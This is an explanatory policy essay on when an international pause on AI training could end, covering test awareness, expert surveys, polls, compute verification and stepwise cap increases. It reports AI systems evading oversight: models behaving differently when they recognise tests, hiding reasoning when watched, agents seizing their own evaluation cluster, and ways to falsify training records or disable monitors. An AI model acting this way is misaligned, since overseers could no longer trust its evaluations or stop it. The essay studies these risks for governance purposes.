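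Researchers could repair failures once they had seen them, and the repairs worked in ordinary use as well as in tests. But their experience with earlier models had not led them to expect these failures, which they discovered only by building the new model and letting people use it. OpenAI concluded that this experience supported releasing models gradually and learning from each release. Under a pause, developers could not learn this way about models above the cap.

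### Testing the resemblance during a pause

Researchers could still make useful comparisons by developing a method on small models and testing it, unchanged, on models just below the cap. If a technique for finding hidden goals succeeded 95% of the time at 10^22 FLOP, 94% at 10^23 and 93% at 10^24, a reasonable forecast for 10^25 would be about 92%. If the results were instead 95%, 90% and 75%, governments would have good reason to keep the cap where it is.

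Researchers could also use models that developers trained before the pause, many of which took more than ten times the compute that the MIRI draft allows for new ones. They could develop a method on permitted models and then test it on these larger ones. The draft's separate limit on further training would rule out methods that need to retrain a large model extensively, but researchers could still test monitors, attacks and interpretability tools.

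These old models would become less useful over time. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three a year, a new model at 10^24 FLOP would match a two-year-old model trained with nine times as much compute, so the older model would no longer stand in for a more capable one. The draft's restrictions on research should slow these improvements. Even then, the comparison is most informative about models similar to existing ones. It could support raising a cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP but would be weak evidence for raising it to 10^27.

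Each method also requires a different kind of resemblance. Monitoring the chain of thought will keep working only if larger models still reason in readable text, and containment will keep working only if they are not much better at finding security flaws. If drafters name the property each method depends on, inspectors can at least track whether it weakens as permitted models improve.

### Models that recognise a test

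Nearly all testing relies on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. A model with test awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, might behave well only because it recognises the test, as drivers slow down near a speed camera.

Test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model passes 100 realistic tests without a failure, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3% of such situations. But if it recognised 60 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 40 are informative, and the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. If a more capable model recognised 95, the rate could be as high as about 45%, although the published result would be the same perfect score.

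Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them, and current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases recommend that developers track how often models recognise a test and set thresholds that block a run if awareness gets too high. A treaty could use the same rule and accept a test result only if inspectors showed that the model had probably not recognised the test.

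Inspectors can more easily tell whether a model knows it is being tested while it reasons in readable text, because it may write that the task looks artificial. As the reasoning becomes less readable, inspectors lose their most convenient sign of test awareness just as they need it more. Developers could not safely train models to stop mentioning tests, because OpenAI's experiment with penalised thoughts suggests that a model might still recognise tests without mentioning them.

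A more promising answer is to make tests more like ordinary use. The tests OpenAI built from its July failures copied real incidents, which may be why better results on them coincided with safer behaviour in actual use. But this approach needs real incidents, and there are none for systems that the pause forbids.

### Whether AI could shorten the wait

AI systems might do much of this research. OpenAI had a team, since disbanded, whose goal was to automate alignment research, and this is also a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. If thousands of copies of a capable model could work on the problem around the clock, results that would take human researchers decades might arrive in a few years, in which case a short pause would be enough.

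Scher and colleagues grant that such a plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now. But they doubt that early systems would be capable enough. They also note that the systems must either be aligned already or do useful work under strict control despite being misaligned. They consider each of these unlikely and think it would be hard to gain justified confidence in either.

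Their draft would create a further obstacle by stopping AI development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. Such a system could discover algorithms good enough to make up for the limits on hardware, and an AI that can do original alignment research probably could too. The draft would therefore forbid the most useful automated researchers, and the faster route would depend on what permitted models can do.

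People can use an AI's research without trusting the AI, as long as they can check the results. A permitted model could write thousands of realistic tests, look for jailbreaks or propose labels for a model's features, and human researchers could then try each result on models that the AI had never seen. Mathematics gives this approach some support, because OpenAI's models have answered questions that people had failed to answer for years, and mathematicians can check those answers without trusting the models. Provable guarantees are a good candidate for a milestone that AI could speed up, because a computer can check the proofs.

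The reply is weaker for the most important question, which is whether a method will control a system ten times larger than any permitted one. No experiment during the pause can directly check that. People would have to judge the argument that the method will work, and a misaligned AI might produce an argument that is convincing but wrong. OpenAI has warned of a related danger, that people may struggle to monitor or direct research as AI does more of it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

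Pachocki thinks AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to keep up with how quickly it could speed up the training of new models. His doubt applies to a world without a pause, where safety research has to keep pace with accelerating capabilities. If a cap held, the research could be slower and still finish in time. Automating safety research is therefore a better reason to expect progress during a pause than to do without one, but governments can't use it to determine how long the pause should last. They could accept results from AI on the same terms as results from people, if independent researchers can reproduce them.

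## Scientific consensus, public consent and social preparation as conditions

Governments could also leave the technical judgment to scientists and end the pause once enough of them agree that it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence, given in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, takes this approach and adds public support as a second condition. It calls for a ban "not lifted before" both conditions hold, which makes them necessary but not sufficient. To turn the Statement into a rule for ending the pause, drafters would have to define each condition exactly and add that the ban ends once both hold.

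### Who counts as a scientist

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It conducted the latest survey in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and analysed 1,580 replies. These researchers know how to build AI systems, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few employees of the leading companies, who know the newest models best, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

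A treaty could count specialists in AI risk instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could qualify with two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a government agency or a think tank. Specialists probably understand the danger better, but some chose the field because they were already worried. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it, which could reflect either knowledge or prior worry.

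### How the question changes the answer

A treaty could allow training to resume once an expert panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was under 10%. That threshold has some basis, since IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which AI Impacts put three versions of the question to different groups of researchers. It asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It asked a second how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and a third how likely it was within the next 100 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*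 (2026) reports how a Harvard audience answered nearly the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts considered a different outcome, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

| Who answered | Outcome in the question | Median answer | Below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent loss of power | 5% | Yes |
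| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% | No |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent loss of power within 100 years | 5% | Yes |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or permanent loss of power | 10% | No |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same | 40–60% | No |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% | Yes |
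| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | No |

In 2023 the rule would have allowed training to resume under one wording of the question and forbidden it under another. The answers were also inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high.

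The choice of average also matters. The mean answer to the general question in 2023 was 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures, so a rule based on the mean would have kept the limits in place. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines results from the same survey with those from an older one and puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% for a country that races ahead.

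Answers to the general question also depend on what experts expect governments to do, which would matter more during a pause. An expert might answer 2% because she expects governments to keep the limits. If the treaty let governments lift the limits on the basis of her answer, doing so would remove the reason for her low estimate. A better question would describe the decision: "If developers may train models with up to 10^25 FLOP for the next two years, under the current inspections, how likely is a catastrophe?"

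Drafters would still have to decide how many experts must agree for there to be a consensus. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that the estimates at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that outsiders have no consensus to defer to. The lack of consensus is a problem for someone who wants advice now, but a condition based on consensus should remain unmet while experts are this divided.

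A consensus condition might also remain unmet after the danger has passed. If 95% of a panel of 1,580 had to agree, 80 researchers could block the end of the pause. Finke expects beliefs to converge as the risks become more apparent, but a successful pause would keep some of them hidden. Discussion may not produce consensus either. The 272 experts rated each risk anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. According to IDM, they still disagreed about which risks mattered most, and no more than 27% of them placed any one risk in their top three.

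### What an expert council should decide

Finke suggests that governments could appoint a council of AI safety experts and lift the limits only if it approves. The council would need a precise task, and Finke describes two.

The council could forecast the overall risk, for example the chance that AI causes human extinction within 25 years, with and without the agreement in force, and compare the two forecasts. Finke's paper proposes ending the agreement if the risk would be "substantially lower with the agreement in place". This must be a slip, since a lower risk would be the best reason to keep the agreement. Presumably Finke means that the agreement should end once it makes little difference to the risk.

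The corrected rule could still end the agreement while the risk is high. If secret projects became so common that the pause no longer reduced the risk, forecasts of the risk with and without the agreement might both be 20%, and the rule would end the agreement. The treaty should therefore also require that the risk without the agreement be low before the agreement ends.

Finke gives two reasons why governments might reject such a forecast. They may weigh the dangers differently from the council, for instance by caring more about mass unemployment and less about AI systems that escape control. They may also be more or less cautious than the council. A government that had promised to follow the forecast would then lose control over a decision it cares about, so it might refuse to join. The council could avoid part of this problem by publishing a separate estimate for each danger and letting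 every government apply its own limits, but its forecast would then no longer determine whether the pause ends.

The other task is to judge whether researchers have solved particular problems. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics with a prize for solving each. The governments would choose the problems when they sign, so they would know what they were agreeing to. The council would only have to decide whether a proposed solution works, which is closer to what scientists normally do.

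Finke objects only to the forecast, but states could also reject the council's verdict. A list of dangers confined to alignment would not satisfy a government that had joined the pause for fear of unemployment. Researchers might also discover a new danger after governments had fixed the list. It would be sensible to give only the verdicts legal force and have the council publish a forecast alongside them as a warning.

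Before writing the list, governments could find out where experts already agree. Finke proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what they consider the main risks and which methods for addressing them are most promising. Finke expects contradictory answers and no clear majority today, but thinks the survey might reveal unexpected agreement between the two countries.

### Strong public buy-in

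Polls are the quickest way to measure public support. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against. The same month, Public First polled over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries, including the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 45% and 51% wanted a pause, and 31% to 40% wanted work on more powerful systems to continue.

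The two American results differ by at least 17 percentage points. One likely reason is that one poll asked about a bill that pairs the pause with new safety rules, while the other asked people to weigh a pause against the benefits of further development. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a third poll, with the headline result that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A government could cite a poll to support almost any policy within the range of these results.

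All three polls also concern slowing or stopping, but the people administering a treaty would need to know whether the public agrees to start again. If support for a pause fell from 50% to 40%, people might have come to trust the safety research or just lost interest. Roussel and colleagues cite a finding that 64% of Americans believe nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That is closer to what a treaty would require, but it doesn't show whose demonstration these people would accept.

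A legislative vote has a date and a legal result, and the members can study the evidence first. The bill in the Data for Progress poll, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt advanced development until a new federal regulator exists and has set safety rules, which everyone could see had or hadn't happened. But if Congress created a weak regulator, the pause would end with the danger unchanged. In China, where the ruling party controls the legislature, a vote would show little about what the public wants.

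A referendum would measure public consent directly, and the result would be hard to dispute. But the United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and holding one each time the limit rises would be slow in any country. Legislative votes are more practical where elections are free, and repeated, identically worded polls can serve as a check on them.

Deciding whose public should count is harder. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory of the Statement, argues that unless superintelligence is developed by global consensus, everyone will share its risks but not its benefits. If consent from the United States and China were enough, the roughly four-fifths of the world's people who live elsewhere would bear the risk without a say. But requiring every country's consent would let any one of them prolong the pause indefinitely. Finke notes that data on public support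 is sparse in most countries, so little is known about what most people outside the United States and China think.

Consent in one country also depends on what people expect other countries to do. Nearly half of Donald Trump's voters in the six-country poll thought the United States should not fall behind in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. But *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză* (Dima, 2026) reports that many people in several of the countries would accept falling behind if it made AI safer. Pollsters should therefore tell respondents whether rivals would resume under the same limits.

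### Technical standards or democratic ones

In a 2023 forum debate, a supporter of a pause proposed ending it only with a global consensus on safety or a global democratic mandate. A critic answered that this was practically unachievable and would be wrong even if achievable. The critic argued that the typical voter cannot judge whether it is safe to build larger models, so rigorous technical standards would be better than vague democratic ones.

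Evidence suggests that people are bad at estimating the risk from AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk to humanity differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. A compute cap should not be based on an average of such estimates.

Technical expertise cannot settle how much risk to accept. Engineers might agree that a dam has a one in 1,000 chance of failing each year, but they cannot calculate whether cheap electricity is worth that risk to the village below. AI researchers face the same difficulty. In 2023, 68% of those surveyed thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. In a 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said faster progress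 would make them most optimistic about the future, and another 34% chose slower progress.

The two positions are compatible if the public or its representatives first set the highest acceptable risk and experts then judge whether the actual risk is below it. The second step is the weak point because experts' estimates depend so much on how the questions are worded.

The supporter of a pause also expected the public to be more cautious than the experts. The evidence is mixed. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert answered 62% and the median member of the public 35%. But in a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. The public may expect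 fewer disasters than experts do and still see less reason to take the risk.

### Preparing society

The other possible conditions in the MIRI draft's commentary concern misuse, a monitored global project, unemployment and concentration of power. Each added condition makes it less likely that the pause will end. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of being met within ten years, the chance that all are met is 64% with two conditions and 26% with six. Each condition should therefore be justified, and a reasonable test is whether raising the limit before it is met could cause harm that governments could not repair.

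Unemployment mostly fails this test. Mass job losses would be painful, but governments can raise benefits or retrain people after the losses begin. Waiting for a complete solution could also take forever. IDM reports that in the study of 272 experts, inequality and unemployment remained more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030 even if governments and organisations took cost-effective precautions. Finke suggests a more modest requirement, that every member state submit a report on its plans for advanced AI in a fixed format. This is easy to check and would delay nobody for long, but a state could submit a useless plan. Scher and colleagues think leaders will want years to understand such problems, and a government that joined because of unemployment may insist on more than a report.

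Concentration of power passes the test, because people who control a far more capable AI system could use it to stop anyone from taking that control away. Scher and colleagues warn that a company that built an aligned superintelligence might give this power to between one and ten people. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. A treaty could not wait for healthy politics everywhere, but it could bar any single person or company from changing or deploying a model above the old limit without the approval of independent overseers.

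Misuse controls belong in the test too. If criminals steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, they can copy them freely and nobody can recall them. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October survey of 103 AI researchers, most of whom saw the main risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. The sample is small, but weapons and cyberattacks were also the concern named most often in the larger study. Finke suggests judging these controls by how well they prevent incidents with existing technology. Inspectors could also examine the security of each developer that wants to train above the old limit separately, so that one careless company would not hold back the rest.

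A global AI project is a different kind of condition because it is an institution, not evidence that AI has become safe. Finke argues that competing companies cannot slow down alone without being overtaken. A single project could spend more time on safety while everyone else remained under the old limits. But Finke acknowledges that the project would need its own rules for when to train larger models, so governments would still face the original question, though without the pressure of a race.

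Making the project a condition also creates a new way to block the end of the pause. Finke notes that if the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country would gain considerable influence over how long the agreement lasts. A single project would also concentrate power, which another condition on the same list is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues ask only for worldwide monitoring, which states might accept more readily than joint ownership. Governments could choose to resume training through such a project once the other conditions hold, but they should not have to build it before they can raise the limit.

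## Being able to verify and stop again as a condition

Governments could accept all the evidence described so far and still be wrong about the next generation of models. In case they are, a further condition for loosening the limits would be that each party can see what the others are training and can halt a run that breaks the new limit.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use *Off Switch* to mean the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand, and *Halt* to mean the stop itself. They want governments to build the switch before anyone agrees to use it, partly because people who doubt that alignment is a serious problem may still want the option. Governments would still need the switch when a pause ends, since they may have to stop again after resuming training.

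Being ready to verify and stop again is separate from complying with today's limits and from meeting the relaxation conditions already discussed. Suppose every large data centre stands idle during a pause, as required, and alignment research progresses enough to satisfy the scientists. The parties would still not be ready if inspectors had no way to measure how much computation a working data centre puts into one model.

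### Why a raised cap can be harder to check than a ban

Raising the cap makes verification harder, because inspectors have to tell permitted large runs from forbidden ones rather than only establish that a large run is taking place. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, a site with 10,000 of them reaches 10^24 FLOP in three days and 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. With the cap at 10^24, inspectors can object almost as soon as they see so many chips training one model. If the cap rises to 10^25, the same run stays legal for about 29 days, and the chips, electricity use and network traffic look the same after it crosses the limit as before.

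Developers could also disguise one long run as several short ones. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP per run, five runs of that size would each comply, but if each started from the model that the previous one produced, the final model would have had five times the permitted compute. Inspectors would need to know which earlier model, if any, each run started from.

Raising the cap also weakens one of the more promising physical barriers to large training runs, which is to allow only slow connections between groups of chips. In a common training method, each group processes different data and exchanges its updates to the model with the other groups after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an update might take up 200 gigabytes. A connection of 400 gigabits per second carries that in four seconds, while one of 1 gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes, which makes large training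 runs impractical. Ordinary use could continue over slow connections because answering users' questions needs very little traffic between groups. But a site permitted to train at 10^25 FLOP needs its fast connections back, so inspectors there would have to rely on measurement instead.

A higher cap, however, makes secret sites easier to find, because exceeding it takes more chips. A violator would need about 80 H100s to exceed 10^24 FLOP within a year, but about 800 to exceed 10^25, and those would draw roughly as much power as 800 homes. Raising the cap therefore shifts the difficulty from finding hidden chips to judging what declared chips are doing.

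Inspectors would gain experience under a ban too, from the supervised runs that the MIRI draft permits below its cap. Those runs are probably too small to be dangerous.

### What inspectors can and cannot yet do

Scher (2025), who co-wrote the MIRI draft, went through most of the components in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, and was confident about the hardware but much less so about what people do with it. The prototypes may have improved since then.

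Governments could find large data centres with existing methods. Companies often announce them, and a site with 50,000 H100s uses as much electricity as a sizeable town. New chips are also fairly easy to track. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories in the world make the main processing component of all advanced AI chips, and inspectors could record everything that leaves them. Small existing clusters are harder to find. Scher would rely on laws that require owners to report their chips, on whistleblowers, and on challenge inspections, in which one state requests a visit to a suspicious site in another. But he is unsure how one government could confirm that another's citizens had reported their chips.

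Putting the chips into monitored sites requires no new technology either. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities in dozens of countries. Monitoring the chips would still require an equivalent body for AI, and an agreement giving that body the right to enter the sites.

Measuring the size of a training run is partly solved. Inspectors can calculate the most compute a site could have used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time elapsed. That is enough for a small site. At a large site, which may train models and serve millions of users at once, this figure will usually be far above the cap, so inspectors also need to know what the chips were doing.

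One approach is to build chips that record their own work and resist tampering. Scher considers this something like the gold standard, but current chips are not secure enough against a government that owns them and can take them apart. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and develop the on-chip mechanisms in the meantime. Better mechanisms would let people use more chips for safe purposes with fewer inspections.

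Inspectors can also repeat part of the work. The owner keeps a record of what the chips did, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces elsewhere and compare the results. If the owner has falsified 1% of the pieces, inspectors who rerun 300 of them have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Rerunning can't detect chips that the owner left out of the record, so it works only if inspectors have already counted the chips correctly. Scher classed both this method and limits on the connections between chips as early-stage research. Better techniques for training across distant sites might make those limits ineffective.

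Checking that developers use only approved methods is harder still. Governments might allow training at 10^25 FLOP on condition that nobody penalises a model's written reasoning, since OpenAI's experiment suggested that such penalties teach models to hide their cheating. A run with the penalty takes about the same number of operations as one without it, so measuring compute would not show whether a developer had used it. Inspectors would have to read the training code and confirm that the developer ran it, perhaps by rerunning samples of the training. The MIRI draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers for the related problem of verifying a ban on certain AI research, and Scher called this one of the plan's weak points.

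Outside evaluators have at least begun working inside companies. In November 2026, four researchers published through METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). The safety researcher Paul Christiano complained that three METR researchers had spent weeks examining Anthropic's private data but could not publish the results (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). He presumably meant the data behind the assessment, since METR did publish the assessment itself. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by thezvi, describes that data as redacted.

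A government on the other side of a treaty would want more access than METR had. If it relied on METR, it would have to trust METR's account of the data, and METR's researchers could enter only because Anthropic agreed. But wider access also creates more opportunities for theft, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. A reasonable compromise would let inspectors examine everything on site but take away only their verdict.

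Inspectors must also be able to stop any training run they find. Cutting the power would stop the computers, but developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a copy from the last day may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so a halt would also have to include locking up the copies. The off switch should be physical and separate from the computers it controls. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to Christiano and Wiblin, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster that ran their own evaluation. A stop command sent through that cluster might not have worked.

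### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Christiano made readiness central to the Hinton Lectures he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He helped invent the method of training models on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, and he founded the Alignment Research Center. He is also on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. According to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, the final lecture dealt with scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation.

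AI systems increasingly do the research that improves AI, and Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He doesn't expect progress to slow by itself. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" that it will in the next four years. He thinks that if progress speeds up sharply, developers will quite likely lose control of their systems.

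Developers would then need to slow down in the middle of the acceleration, which Christiano expects to be costly and painful. Security at the leading companies is too weak, so if one of them held back a powerful model for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the model or the techniques for building it would leak or be stolen. He also thinks risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for anyone to notice in time that things are going wrong. Christiano concludes that developers should probably slow down now, until security, governance and risk management are good enough for society to be able to slow down later.

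The point about theft is persuasive, because a halt is much more fragile once a dangerous model exists and a thief can resume where the careful developer stopped. thezvi adds that the careful developer would then be in a close race with someone even less able to proceed safely. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is more hopeful about coordination. In an interview presented by Tom Reed, he says you could probably list fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough to slow AI down. That may be true while only a few companies can build such models, but theft could put a model in the hands of someone outside that group who hasn't agreed to slow down.

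The argument is weaker when it moves from needing brakes to slowing down while someone builds them. Governments could pay for better security and chip monitoring without restricting training at all. Whether that would be enough depends on how soon the acceleration comes, and Christiano stresses that any figure he gives for the risk of an AI takeover is a subjective opinion. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the more modest argument that there is a strong case for "building the brakes", meaning having the option to restrain AI if better evidence shows that safety requires it. It argues that the hard questions are about which restraints are feasible and desirable in practice. A government that shares Christiano's estimate has reason to slow down at once, because the brakes may otherwise arrive too late, while one that expects ten more years of gradual progress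 could build them first.

### Whether good brakes justify going on

Suppose a pause has lasted several years, the parties can see and stop each other's training runs, and alignment is still unsolved. Someone might argue that training should resume anyway because developers will learn more from larger models than from small ones and can stop at the first sign of trouble.

The ability to stop again helps only if developers can see the warning sign in time. Let *p* be the chance that the next step up produces a model its developers cannot control, *d* the chance that they notice before it is too late, and *s* the chance that a stop then works. The risk of disaster is *p*(1 − *ds*). With invented values of 10% for *p*, 50% for *d* and 90% for *s*, the risk is 5.5%, compared with 10% if developers had no way to stop. Making every stop work would reduce the risk only to 5%, whereas raising *d*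 to 90% would reduce it to 1.9%. At 5.5% per step, five steps would carry a total risk of about 25%.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives an example of how hard it can be to verify that a model is safe. When testers examined OpenAI's model Astra, it recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning once it was told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. The company could easily have held the model back, but the tests gave no clear warning and no rule required it to wait for a clear answer.

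Readiness to stop can therefore justify a somewhat bolder step than the alignment evidence alone would, but it can't replace that evidence. Christiano's own condition requires more than the ability to stop, because good risk management includes noticing trouble, but how much more is open to interpretation. Wiblin's introduction to the lectures lists security, governance and risk management as the things to wait for, whereas thezvi's summary lists security and alignment. The two may be closer than they look, since noticing that a model has begun to work against its developers requires many of the tools that alignment researchers are trying to build. Barnett and Scher support both the Off Switch and the Halt, but list as a drawback that together they are "not a complete strategy". They would keep the Halt until the field is justifiably confident that progress can resume without catastrophic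 risk.

Readiness can also be lost over time, because inspectors who could judge one year's training runs may not understand those done a year or two later. According to BetaKit, Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, so that they will need AI systems to review other AI systems.

### "Not ready" as a permanent excuse

A government that wants the pause to continue can misuse this condition by pointing to some form of cheating that inspectors might miss, since no inspection system catches everything. It may even keep inspectors out of its own data centres and then complain that they lack experience. The security requirement is especially open-ended. thezvi thinks it seems impossible to protect a model from theft by a state if it runs in several companies' data centres around the world, though a model that stays inside one company has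 at least some chance. If the treaty required protection from every state for every model in public use, training might never resume.

A government in a hurry could also make the opposite mistake of declaring the inspectors ready just because they have offices, staff and a manual.

A practical exercise with a pass mark agreed in advance would make both moves harder. Before the cap rises from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, an independent team could try to cheat in several ways:

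- It buys a few hundred chips through front companies and hides them in each country, and inspectors have six months to find them.
- It carries out 120 small training runs under a mock limit of 10^21 FLOP. Half break the limit or use a forbidden method, and inspectors must work out which.
- It lets AI agents inside a monitored site try to falsify the records and disable the monitors.
- It orders stops without warning, and measures how long it takes to cut the power and secure every copy of the model.

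The small runs would be cheap and would not break the pause, since 100 H100s reach 10^21 FLOP in about seven hours. If inspectors caught all 60 violations, the parties could be 95% confident that inspectors would miss fewer than about 5% of similar ones. Inspectors should also have to clear nearly all the lawful runs, because otherwise they could pass the test by flagging every run. The time allowed for stopping a run should depend on the size of the largest site. After reaching a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a run would exceed it by 10% in about three more days on 10,000 H100s, or in seven more hours on 100,000.

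Passing the exercise would not raise the cap by itself, because the safety evidence would still have to be good enough. But a party that then objected to verification would have to name a method of cheating that the exercise left out, and inspectors would test that method within, say, three months. If the inspectors failed the exercise, they would publish what went wrong and repeat the exercise within six months. A determined government could keep inventing objections, but each would be a specific claim that others could check.

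The exercise has the same weakness as tests on small models, because cheating with 100 chips may not resemble cheating with 100,000. It is also a poor test of political will, since a government that cooperates in a drill may refuse to stop a real run on which its leading company has spent a billion dollars. To test this, each government could choose one lawful run in the other's country and have inspectors halt it for two days. The companies would protest, and each government would see whether the other gave in to them.

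## Raising the training limit in steps

Even if the safety evidence is good enough and the inspectors have passed their exercise, governments would still have to decide how far to raise the limit on training compute. If they raised it from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP at once, they would be relying on evidence from models trained with a thousandth as much compute. Raising it in three tenfold steps would let researchers study models trained at each new limit before anyone trained with more compute.

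### One step from start to finish

The parties could agree on the procedure in advance. The starting cap in this example comes from the MIRI draft, and the other numbers are only illustrations.

1. The cap stands at 10^24 FLOP. The treaty's technical body reports on the best models that developers have trained under it.
2. The body proposes a new cap of 10^25 FLOP and sets the pass marks for models of that size, but keeps the test questions secret.
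3. One American and one Chinese developer, each with an approved safety case for the run, train a single model at 10^25 FLOP in a monitored site. Everyone else keeps to the old cap.
4. Independent teams spend three months testing both models at the gate.
5. If the models pass, a few thousand approved people use them for six months while inspectors watch for problems. Nobody may use them to develop other AI systems.
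6. The governments decide whether to raise the cap for every developer with good enough security.

The six-month observation period is included because ordinary use exposes problems that tests miss, as OpenAI found with its long-horizon model in July 2026. Training two models helps explain a failure. If only one fails, the cause is probably how its developer trained it, but if both fail in the same way, their size is the more likely cause.

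If a model fails a gate, the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP and inspectors lock up the model. Researchers may still study it inside the monitored site, since it is the best evidence anyone has about models of that size. The developer may try again with new tests once a fix has worked on permitted models. After a second failure, the treaty could require a smaller step, say to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If researchers find the same fault in permitted models, the parties should consider lowering the cap.

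### How large a step should be

Small steps keep each new model similar to those researchers have already studied, and make warnings more likely. A model that is slightly better than its predecessor at breaking out of a sandbox may try, fail and leave traces, whereas a much better one may succeed the first time.

But if each gate takes a year, a thousandfold increase takes three years in tenfold steps and seven years in threefold steps. During the extra four years, the agreement might collapse, or a secret project might overtake the lawful ones.

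Forecasts of new abilities could help drafters choose where each step ends. Pachocki, for example, expects new abilities at log-perplexities between 0.68 and 0.7. A cautious step would therefore end at a size where developers forecast a log-perplexity just above 0.7, so that the next gate would come before anyone trained a model in that range.

### Why a fixed cap still allows better models

Drafters also need to know how much capability rises while the cap stays fixed. Suppose better algorithms multiply training efficiency by *g* each year. After *t* years, a training run of *C* FLOP gives about the same capability as a run of *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP would have given at the start. *C* × *g*^*t* is the run's effective compute.

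The table applies the formula to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The last two columns show how many H100 chips would have to run for a year to train a model as capable as the cap originally allowed.

| Years since the cap began | Effective compute at 3x a year | Effective compute at 6x a year | H100s needed at 3x | H100s needed at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 27 | 13 |
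| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9 | 2 |
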